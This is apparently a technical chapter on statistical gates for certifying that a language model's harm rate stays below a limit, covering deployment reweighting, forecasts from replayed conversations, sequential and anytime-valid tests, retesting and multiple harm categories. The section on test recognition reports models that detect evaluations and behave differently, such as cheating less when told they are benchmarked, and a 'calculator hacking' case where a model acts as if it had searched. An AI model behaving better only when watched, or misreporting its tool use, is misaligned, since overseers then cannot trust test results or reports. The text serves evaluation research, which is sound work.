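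This is consistent with the example of the 40 templates. A program could also draw prompts at random from those templates, and the draws would be independent, but the exact bound would hold only for a population made up of those 40 templates. The problem would then lie in the description of the population rather than in the formula, and a reader can at least inspect that description.

Chaudhary and colleagues used the language to show, with 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts. In driving scenarios with right turns in the rain, the image-reading model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time.

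Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the idea to whole conversations. They sample each conversation as a random sequence of questions from a graph that links questions with similar meanings. They can choose the questions at random, follow a path of related ones, or adapt the choice as the conversation proceeds. For the worst model tested, the certified lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response was as high as 70%.

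Because these results are lower bounds, they can show that a model exceeds the harm threshold but not that it stays below it. An upper bound from the same data could show that a model stays below the threshold, but only for conversations generated in the same way. Real users don't choose questions by walking through a graph of harmful requests, so a regulator who accepted the bound for deployment would need a reason to think that the walk elicits harm at least as often as real users do.

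### From the test distribution to deployment

Without a linking assumption, which relates the harm rate on the test distribution to the rate in deployment, a bound on the first places no limit on the second, however many prompts the tester runs.

The simplest linking assumption is that deployment contains the same types of prompt as the test, in different proportions. The tester can then reweight the results. Suppose a test contains 2,000 ordinary prompts, with one harmful output, and 500 hostile ones, with 20. The pooled rate is 0.84%, but it describes only a population in which a fifth of prompts are hostile. For a share s of hostile prompts, the harm rate is

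$$p_{\text{deploy}}=(1-s)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}+s\,p_{\text{hostile}}$$

With s = 1%, the estimate is 0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.09%. The tester also computes a 97.5% upper bound for each type, 0.28% and 6.11%, so that both bounds hold in at least 95% of tests.

| Hostile share in deployment | Estimated harm rate | 95% upper bound | Verdict with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.34% | pass |
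| 10% | 0.45% | 0.86% | pass |
| 20% | 0.84% | 1.44% | fail |

The model passes if at most about 12% of users' prompts are hostile. The developer may know that share from earlier products, but it can change after release, for instance when someone publishes a successful attack. The calculation also assumes that the hostile prompts in the test are as dangerous as the ones users will write.

Reweighting can't correct for types of prompt that the test lacks. If such prompts make up 1% of real use, they could add a full percentage point to the harm rate, so no model could be shown to clear a 1% threshold without a further assumption. If the test bounds the harm rate on all other prompts at 0.5%, the missing types could make up at most about 0.5% of real use for the model to pass.

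A model's harm rate on a test set can be very different from its rate in production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares production rates with results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real user prompts that had induced misbehaviour in the past. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in 63 of every 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, a rate about 330 times lower. It produced no extremist content on the challenging prompts, but did so in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses in traffic.

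The difference in level matters more because the test also didn't reliably show which of two models was safer. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing more than doubled on the challenging prompts but fell by almost half in production.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues try to remove the need for reweighting by testing on real traffic. They sample conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. A language model then grades that response for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of responses it flags is the forecast for the new model's deployment. After release, the same grader labels real traffic, which gives a rate to compare with the forecast. The two rates could agree and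 still both be wrong if the grader has a constant bias.

Across three GPT-5-series releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that the graders found in production, though the forecasts for releases before GPT-5.4 were retrospective. When a category's rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories that the challenging prompts also cover, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 such cases, and the challenging prompts were right in 7.

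The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the realized rate was 35.2. This case shows that a confidence bound gives little protection when test conditions differ from deployment. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 earlier conversations in the study, it rested on about three flagged responses, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000, about a ninth of the realized rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one, and calculate that with a perfect simulated environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

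The team had also preregistered its comparisons, meaning that it recorded the hypotheses and tests before seeing the outcomes. The results were mixed:

- **Against the previous model's rates.** The simulation was supposed to beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis got no support.
- **Against the challenging prompts.** The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team had corrected an error in this baseline after seeing the outcomes, and therefore doesn't treat the result as confirmatory.

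A third hypothesis concerned behaviours outside the 20 categories. The team improved its pipeline in April 2026, so the main forecasts date from after the release of GPT-5.4, although nobody on the team had looked at the outcome data by then. With the original forecasts, made before the release, the advantage over the challenging prompts was not significant (p = 0.13).

The failure in the first comparison matters less than it seems, because many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. A gate is meant for cases where rates do change. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least half, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new model's rate than the old rate was.

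To use such forecasts in a gate, a developer could require the forecast to be at most a fifth of the limit. For GPT-5.4, that margin would have been wide enough in 19 of 20 categories. This doesn't guarantee 95% reliability, because even if the categories were a random sample, one failure in 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The forecasts were also too low in 12 categories and too high in only 7, and underestimates are the more dangerous error.

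The rate being estimated also changes over time. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The traffic excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

Outside auditors have no access to private traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with private traffic to 2.44 with WildChat, which is still low enough to tell common failures from rare ones. Both methods use plain sampling, so they would usually miss very rare failures.

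### When the model recognises the test

Even a test with exactly the right mix of requests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The measured harm rate then depends on a feature of every test prompt that is almost never present in real prompts.

Current models can usually distinguish evaluations from real use. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of these judgements seemed to be based on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. The model detects evaluations more often when asked than when unprompted. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 identified the task as an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to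 26.8% of such tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models far more often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which includes results from its pre-release testing. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure doesn't show how far off the test results were.

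Other evidence suggests that the distortion can go in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which peralice describes as tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 would pass a gate with a 10% limit only if the line was included.

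Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test shifted the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted them substantially the other way. A gate built on such tests would fail some models that behave acceptably in real use.

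A tester therefore can't correct for recognition with a fixed factor, and developers don't yet publish enough to estimate one for each model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for this. Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

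More prompts don't solve the problem either. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, that policy caps the total information from the results. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and then behaving well throughout. A clean result is then at least half as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, whether the test has 300 prompts or 3 million. A regulator who starts with even odds can't reduce the probability that the model is unsafe below one in three. The earlier regulator, who needed a likelihood ratio of 0.01, would first have to establish that the chance of an unsafe model recognising the test and behaving well is under 1%.

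Replayed conversations reduce the problem because they look like real use. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in three ways, and on each measure the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in production. They replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, which is easier than replaying an older model's. Tasks with tools are harder to disguise, because the simulation has to invent the files and network responses that the model would have found. When the simulation had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

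## Testing in stages, stopping early and testing again

All the gates so far use a number of prompts fixed in advance. Testers often want to stop early when a model is clearly bad, or to add prompts when it narrowly misses the limit. The 5% cap on false passes may not hold if they do, because it was calculated on the assumption that the results don't affect when testing stops.

### How repeated looks raise the false-pass risk

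Suppose a model produces one harmful output in 299 and fails the running gate. The developer asks for 174 more prompts, because one harmful output in 473 would pass. If a second harmful output appears, the developer asks for 155 more, and so on. At each stage the tester computes the ordinary 95% bound from all the outputs so far. The table shows how the risk grows for a model with a true rate of exactly 1%.

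| Prompts so far | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance that the model has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |

Any one of these rows would be a valid gate on its own, but using them in succession more than doubles the risk. Checking after every output would not increase the risk further, because the count of harmful outputs never falls, so a model that meets the bound at 500 prompts has already met it at 473.

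The risk keeps rising as long as testing continues. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. A developer willing to test indefinitely could therefore get any model whose true harm rate is exactly at the threshold to pass.

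The risk grows faster when the first looks come early. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. The experimenter checked the scores after every 10 pupils per group and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. This rule produced a false positive in 19.5% of trials by the tenth look and in 37.6% by the hundredth.

A tester can stop early to fail a model without changing the verdict. In a test that allows four harmful outputs, for example, the model can't pass once a fifth appears. Passing a model early requires a different rule.

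### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a rule in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After every output, the tester computes how much better a safe rate p_S explains the results than the limit p_L does. With k harmful outputs in n, this likelihood ratio is

$$R_n=\left(\frac{p_S}{p_L}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_S}{1-p_L}\right)^{n-k}$$

Let α be the acceptable chance of a false pass and β the acceptable chance of a false fail at the safe rate. Wald's rule is to pass the model as soon as the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α, fail it as soon as the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continue testing.

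For a limit of 1%, a safe rate of 0.2%, α = 5% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. Each harmless output multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99 = 1.008, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.2. A model passes after 360 prompts with no harmful output. It fails if it produces two harmful outputs within the first 122 prompts or three within the first 323.

The fixed plan for the same requirements has 773 prompts and allows three harmful outputs. If it also stops at the fourth harmful output, it uses an average of 759 prompts for a model with a 0.2% harm rate and 393 for a model at 1%. Wald's test uses about 532 and 311 prompts (30% and 21% fewer), and it passes the 0.2% model slightly more often (94% against 93%). But Wald's test has no maximum length. A model at 0.5% takes about 625 prompts on average, and roughly one test in six is still running after 960 prompts.

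The boundaries are also approximations. Each harmful output cuts the ratio fivefold, so a failing test usually ends well below the lower boundary, which shifts both error rates. In this example, the true chance of a false pass is 5.2%. Raising the upper boundary from 18 to 1/α = 20 guarantees that it is below 5%.

Stopping early matters most when each test case is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and a complex agent that costs $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj expected Wald's test to halve the number of runs, but measured a 78% reduction in all three scenarios tested. The saving depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold, so it may be smaller for a model close to the threshold.

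### Planned looks with a shared error budget

Checking after every output is impractical when people label the outputs in batches. Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, schedule a few checks in advance and divide the 5% error allowance among them.

For example, a tester could allow a 1% risk of wrongly passing a model at an early check. A model with a harm rate at the 1% limit has just under a 1% chance of producing 459 harmless outputs in a row, so a model that does this passes. Any other model continues to 930 prompts and passes if it produces at most four harmful outputs in total. The chance that a model at the limit passes at either check is 4.99%.

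The closest fixed plan uses 913 prompts and also allows four harmful outputs. Both plans pass a model with a 0.2% harm rate about 96% of the time. The two-stage plan can use up to 17 more prompts than the fixed plan, but it averages about 742 prompts for models with this harm rate because 40% of them pass at the first look.

Trial designers usually make the early look very strict, to keep most of the allowed chance of error for the end. In Patra and Jha's example, an O'Brien–Fleming design with two looks requires a p-value below about 0.005 halfway and about 0.048 at the end. These add up to slightly more than 0.05, which is allowed because the same data contribute to both looks, so the two chances of error overlap. The guarantee covers only the planned looks, so it no longer holds if the developer asks for an extra one at 700 prompts.

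### Betting against the claim that the rate is at least 1%

An e-process allows testers to check the results at any time, planned or not. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, here "the harm rate is 1% or more". The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 1% and unfavourable if it is higher, so the gambler can't expect to profit if the hypothesis is true. A large gain is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

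Suppose the gambler bets that the rate is 0.2%. Each harmless output multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, a gain of 0.8%. Each harmful output multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, a loss of 80%. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.99\times\frac{0.998}{0.99}+0.01\times\frac{0.002}{0.01}=0.998+0.002=1$$

so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, the average is below 1.

The gate passes the model when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk. Ville's inequality guarantees that this rarely happens by luck:

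$$P\left(\text{the stake ever reaches }\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha$$

A gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. No quitting rule makes such a game profitable, so if gamblers quit on reaching 20, their average final stake is still at most 1. If more than 5% of them finished with 20, they alone would bring the average above 1. The 5% limit holds however long the game lasts, which makes the method anytime-valid, meaning the tester can look after every output and stop for any reason, including a lack of money.

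This is Wald's likelihood ratio test without the lower boundary. A regulator who waits until the results favour the safe rate by 100 to 1, as in Kaur's example, also limits the chance of a false pass to 1%, however often they check.

The next table compares the bet with fixed-size plans.

| Harmful outputs | Prompts needed in a fixed-size plan | Prompts needed with the bet on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
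| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,177 |

A run with no harmful outputs passes after 373 outputs instead of 299. Offsetting one harmful output takes about 200 harmless ones, because each harmless output adds a gain of only 0.8% and a harmful one causes a loss of 80%. In every row, the test needs more prompts than the fixed plan, but the tester doesn't have to choose a row beforehand. A model with a 0.2% harm rate passes after 373 outputs in 47% of tests and after about 620 on average, and always passes eventually if testing continues.

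The choice of bet affects how quickly good models pass, but not the 5% guarantee. With the bet on 0.2%, a model whose true rate is 0.5% roughly breaks even and could stay in testing for a very long time. A bet on 0.5% suits that model better. The stake then halves with each harmful output. A model that produces no harmful outputs passes after 595 prompts, and one whose true rate is 0.5% passes after about 1,900 on average.

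A gambler could also bet everything on a rate of zero. Each harmless output would multiply the stake by 1/0.99, and the first harmful one would reduce it to zero. The stake would reach 20 after 299 harmless outputs, so the running gate is equivalent to this bet. A tester who doesn't know which rate to expect can split the stake among several bets, or adjust the bet before each output using the results so far.

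The bet is fair only if each new output has at least a 1% chance of being harmful when the null hypothesis is true, whatever came before. A test set sorted by topic can violate this condition. If the first 400 prompts are about cooking and the dangerous ones come later, the model passes before the dangerous prompts are tested. Runs of related prompts from one template cause the same problem. The tester should draw every prompt independently from the whole distribution.

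Allowing a test to stop at any time also reduces its power. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-process produced false positives in about 2% of trials, well below its guaranteed maximum of 5%. When the app did work, the e-process detected the effect in 48% of trials by the time each group had 400 pupils, whereas a single test planned for that size would have detected it in about 81%. A tester who knows there will be only two or three looks at the data is usually better off with a group-sequential design.

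Results from separate stages can be combined by multiplying the stakes. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) applies this to drug approval. After each trial, the regulator multiplies the new evidence into the total and either approves the drug or asks for more evidence. The developer can then choose the size of the next trial or give up. The chance of approving an ineffective drug stays below a set level throughout. In simulations with data on antibiotics, combining this process with a subsidy raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with a single trial.

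A safety regulator could use the same process but should choose a different bet. If the requirement is that 99% of outputs be harmless, the formula that Artola Velasco and colleagues use amounts to a bet on a harm rate of 0.37%, so a model with no harmful outputs would need 473 outputs to pass.

### Confidence sequences

The same betting method can produce an upper bound that the tester may read at any time. The tester runs a separate bet against every candidate rate, not only 1%, and discards a rate once the stake against it reaches 20. The highest remaining rate is the upper bound. The bounds after each output form a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability the true rate is at or below all of them.

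With bets on 0.2%, the upper bound after 500 harmless outputs is 0.80%, compared with 0.60% for the ordinary bound. After 1,000 it is 0.50%, compared with 0.30%. The betting bound cannot fall below 0.2%, because a bet on 0.2% doesn't win against lower rates. This is another reason to spread or adjust the bets.

Some confidence sequences are far too wide for low limits. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the rate of unacceptable answers to a prompt is below a stated limit, and stops as soon as the interval lies on one side of it. The interval extends in both directions from the measured rate by

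$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the error risk. This width is the same for a measured rate of 0% as for 50%, although results vary much less near 0%. With δ = 5% and a limit of 1%, a model would need about 32,300 harmless outputs to pass, nearly 90 times as many as with the bet on 0.2%. The method is usable for a limit such as 20% but impractical for rare harms.

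### Sequential methods for language models in 2026

Much of the recent work estimates a model's accuracy rather than testing whether its harm rate is below a limit. *CELEUS* (2026) labels questions from a large pool one at a time until a 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 5 percentage points wide. A small language model predicts which of the larger model's answers are wrong. The method labels the most informative cases more often and uses weights to correct for this. On three benchmarks it needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than random selection with a standard e-process. On AG News, a set of 127,600 news items to sort by topic, the median number of labels fell from 15,336 to 5,840.

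The paper also shows that intervals that aren't anytime-valid can miss the true value too often. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, updates its grouping of the questions with the same data it uses for the interval, and stops when the interval is narrow enough. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

An interval 5 points wide is useful for an accuracy of 80% but too wide to tell whether a harm rate is below a 1% limit. Aiming for a narrower interval wouldn't be enough for very low limits, because *CELEUS* also adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the wider population. Even with all 127,600 items, this margin is 0.41 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million items.

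*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) likewise estimates average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' records to choose which to ask next. Its results are a reason to be wary of elaborate selection, because plain random sampling was often competitive and sometimes better. When a selection rule gives some questions a very small chance of being asked, those questions get large weights, and the bets must stay small to remain valid. Predictions from these records also help less when the new model differs from the earlier ones, as a retrained safety model might.

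Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compares two models' accuracy across 57 subjects and examines how many more questions are needed when each subject's results are kept separate. The stronger model was about 10 percentage points more accurate overall. A single confidence sequence, with questions drawn in the proportions of interest, identified the better model after a median of 305 questions. Maintaining a separate sequence for every subject and then combining them took about 24,000 to 30,000 questions. Hait notes that this second method is deliberately conservative and that sharper ways of combining subjects exist. The comparison still supports drawing from the overall mix and keeping one running total when a gate's limit applies to the overall harm rate.

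Zhou and colleagues test a threshold for the worst subgroup instead of the average. Their null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum score in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs. An auditor looks for weak subgroups, choosing each case based on earlier results, and an e-process keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. In a simulation, an auditor who already knew the weak subgroup needed only 15 to 25 cases to reject the null hypothesis.

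They also audited a system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and similar matters from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the test showed that the system fell short of the 83% threshold.

A pass in such an audit is weaker evidence than a fail, because it shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failing subgroup. In the simulations, weak strategies frequently passed models that had a failing subgroup. A developer could use this method to reject a model quickly but would still need a gate with random prompts to pass a model.

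### Retesting and choosing among checkpoints

A developer whose model fails can also start again with new prompts. If the model is unchanged, this amounts to checking repeatedly and discarding the earlier results. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each fresh test, so its chance of passing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In betting terms, the gambler replaces a lost stake with new money, and the 5% guarantee applies to each stake separately. Retesting helps a clearly unsafe model much less. A model with a true harm rate of 2% has only about a 2% chance of passing the running gate at least once in ten attempts.

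An honest developer may have a good reason to retest, since the running gate fails a model with a 0.2% harm rate nearly half the time. The developer could validly plan two tests at 2.5% risk each, with each requiring 368 harmless outputs. This model would pass at least one of them 73% of the time. But a single test with 628 prompts and two harmful outputs allowed would pass it 87% of the time and use fewer prompts than the two tests together, so keeping all the results in one total is better than starting over.

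The problem is the same when the developer changes the model between tests. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, consider a series of updates that are all above the limit, each with a chance η of passing its own test. The chance that at least one of G updates passes is

$$1-(1-\eta)^{G}$$

which approaches 100% as G grows. Skipping the tests isn't an option, because a routine change can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues cite an agent that tests scientific hypotheses, whose rate of false discoveries on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when its developers replaced one Claude model with a smaller one.

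Developers also save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in training, and release the one that scores best. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 1%. The developer tests each on 500 fresh prompts and submits the one with the fewest harmful outputs. Any single checkpoint has a 4% chance of meeting the demonstration rule, but the best of the 20 meets it 56% of the time. The bound for the selected checkpoint looks the same as one for a model tested once, so a reader can't detect the selection unless the developer discloses it.

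### Reusing a test set

Reusing the same prompts adds another error, because the developer can fit the model to them. If a model fails on 20 of 2,000 prompts and then learns to refuse only those 20, repeating the test gives an upper bound of 0.15%, although the true rate is still about 1%.

Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of a version that would pass a reused benchmark perfectly because it behaves correctly on every stored test case, but behaves wrongly on everything else. A developer who keeps each change that improves the score and drops each one that doesn't gradually selects for quirks of the test set, even without intending to.

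### Fresh data, an error budget and a final test

Sun and colleagues propose continual validation, which combines new data for every version with a limited error budget. They developed it for AI systems that analyse data, but it has the same structure as a harm-rate test. The harm is a wrong approval, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they aren't, and the limit is a rate of about 4.5%. For each proposed update, a validator freezes the new version, simulates fresh datasets in which approval would be wrong, and computes an exact upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals. If the bound is above the limit in any scenario, the old version stays in use.

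The confidence level rises with every attempt. Apart from a small reserve, the r-th test receives this share of the total risk δ:

$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

The shares of an endless series of tests add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. For a harm limit of 1% and a total risk of 5%, the budget works out as follows.

| Test | Share of the risk | Harmless outputs needed if none is harmful |
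|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 348 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3rd | 0.34% | 567 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 806 |

The tenth test needs only slightly more than twice as many prompts as the first. This increase keeps the chance of ever passing a version whose harm rate is at or above the limit below 5%, however many versions the developer tries and however it chooses them. In practice, a tester would use larger samples and allow a few harmful outputs so that good versions pass more often.

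In each of 20 repetitions of the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in a row to make the system approve more of the products that deserved it. Without continual validation, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8% in a system for drug equivalence and 18.3% in one that decides whether to launch product features. With continual validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%. The stricter tests also blocked some useful improvements. The drug system kept 82% of the power that an ideal selection of valid updates would have achieved, and the product-feature system kept 96%.

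A budget works only if someone logs every test, including tests of versions the developer later abandons. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) requires developers to declare how they will split the risk among tests before the first release attempt. If they could assign the shares afterwards, they would give the largest share to the test that came closest to passing.

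If a gate compares each release only with the previous one, small increases in the harm rate can add up. Ten increases of 0.1 percentage points each would raise a rate of 0.5% to 1.5%. To prevent this, the same paper suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a running total of the increases. A fixed harm limit also avoids this drift.

For a developer with many checkpoints, a final held-out test is more efficient than dividing the 5% error allowance among them. The developer uses one set of prompts as often as it likes to train, compare and choose models, then freezes one model and tests it once on prompts that played no part in those choices. Because the final test covers only one model, it can use the full 5%, whether the developer chose among 20 checkpoints or 2,000.

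An outside body should hold the final prompts, because a developer that has seen them can't easily show that they didn't influence the model. If the model fails, the next candidate needs new prompts for its final test. The two attempts have to share the 5% risk of error, so the developer should decide before the first attempt how much to keep for a second.

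## Many harm categories, each with its own gate

Developers usually test a model for several kinds of harm. *AILuminate* covers twelve categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and defamation. It gives a system one grade per category and an overall grade based on all the responses.

A system can have a low overall harm rate but a high rate in one category. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 1% of the 1,000 weapons prompts and to none of the other 11,000. Its overall rate is 10 in 12,000, or 0.083%. If the judge made no errors, the system would get the top overall grade, which allows 0.1%, even though its rate on weapons prompts is ten times that limit. A developer who wants every category to be below a limit therefore needs a separate gate for each one.

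If a tester uses twelve gates, each with a 5% risk of a false pass, the overall risk of error depends on how the results are used. A release decision usually requires showing that the model is below the limit in every category. The model must then pass all twelve gates, so the risk of wrongly clearing it is still at most 5%. But if the tester publishes a scorecard of the categories in which the model passed, the risk of at least one false entry can reach 46%.

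### Clearing a model only if it passes every gate

Under the pass-all rule, a model is cleared only if it passes all its gates. Twelve gates with a 5% risk each might seem to add up to a larger overall risk, but under this rule they don't. The proof takes one line. If a model should not be cleared, at least one category, say category j, has a harm rate at or above its limit. The model can't be cleared without passing gate j, so

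$$P(\text{passes all gates})\le P(\text{passes gate } j)\le 5\%$$

The other eleven gates can only lower the probability. The proof doesn't require the gates to be independent, so it also applies to tests that share prompts or a judge.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union (category 1 is too harmful, or category 2 is, and so on), and the model is cleared only if it passes the test for every category, which is the intersection. Berger (1980) proposed the method in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products that must meet several standards at once. The paper's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very difficult to build, but an inspector can test each one separately and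 accept the fabric only if it passes every test.

Berger also identified the worst case, in which one property just fails its standard and all the others are very good. With the twelve gates in the running example (299 prompts each, none harmful, a 1% limit), a model with a 1% harm rate in one category and no harm elsewhere passes just under 5% of the time. With two categories at 1%, the chance is 0.25%. Because the worst case nearly uses up the allowed 5%, loosening the gates would break the guarantee. Lehmann proved that, under stricter conditions, among rules that never turn a pass into a fail when the results improve, the pass-all rule also clears good products at least as often as any other rule with the same risk.

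An unsafe model's chance of passing every gate can be as high as the highest false-pass risk among the gates. For example, if related prompts or a lenient judge raise one gate's false-pass risk to 20%, a model that is unsafe only in that category can pass all twelve gates up to 20% of the time.

The guarantee also depends on what each category's rate measures. *AILuminate* assigns a harmful response to the category of its prompt, even if the response is harmful in another way. In its example, the response to a defamation prompt contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. If all categories have the same limit, this matters little to the pass-all rule, because the response still counts in one of them. But if the limit is 0.1% for weapons and 1% for defamation, weapons instructions in response to a defamation prompt count only against the 1% limit. A tester can avoid this by labelling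 every response for every category. The gates then share data, which the pass-all rule allows.

### An objection from drug regulation

Drug regulators face the same choice when a drug must improve several outcomes. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends no correction if the drug has to work on all of them. It also doesn't let companies relax the individual tests to make up for the difficulty of passing them all.

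Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, object that requiring a drug to pass a separate test on each outcome can be far stricter than intended. If a drug has no effect on either of two outcomes and the tests are independent, its chance of passing both at 2.5% each is 0.0625%. Running each test at about 15.8% would raise that chance to 2.5% and make effective drugs much more likely to pass. They add that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related.

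Such an adjustment would be a mistake for harm gates. With twelve independent gates, it would allow a 78% false-pass risk at each one, because 0.78¹² is about 5%. Each gate would then need only 25 harmless outputs for a 1% limit. A model at the limit in all twelve categories would pass 5% of the time, as intended. But a model with a 5% harm rate in one category, five times the limit, and none elsewhere would pass 28% of the time. The pass-all rule is much stricter than 5% for models that are bad in many categories, but there is no reason to give those models a better chance of passing.

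### A published list of safe categories

The calculation changes if the tester publishes a list of the categories that passed. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit in all twelve categories and each gate has a 5% false-pass risk. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false entry on the list is

$$1-0.95^{12}=46\%$$

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false conclusion among a set of tests. It depends on how many categories are at or above the limit. With six at the limit and six far below it, the rate is 26%. The FDA gives similar figures for drug trials. If each outcome has a 2.5% risk of a false success, the chance of at least one is about 7% for three independent outcomes and 22% for ten. The increase can be smaller if the outcomes are correlated.

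The category grades in *AILuminate* form a list of this kind, and they are based on the measured rate without a confidence bound. Suppose a system's true rate is 0.2% in every category, twice the limit for the top grade, and the judge makes no mistakes. Even if the top grade required zero violations in 1,000 prompts for a category, the system would have an 82% chance of earning at least one top grade it didn't deserve.

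Under a pass-all rule, the developer must choose the categories before the test. *AILuminate* lets organisations leave out categories that are harmful only in some settings, such as sexual content, which is sensible because a product for children and one for novelists need different limits. But if a developer drops whichever categories the model failed and then announces that the model passed "all relevant gates", that claim has the error rate of a list, not of a pass-all rule.

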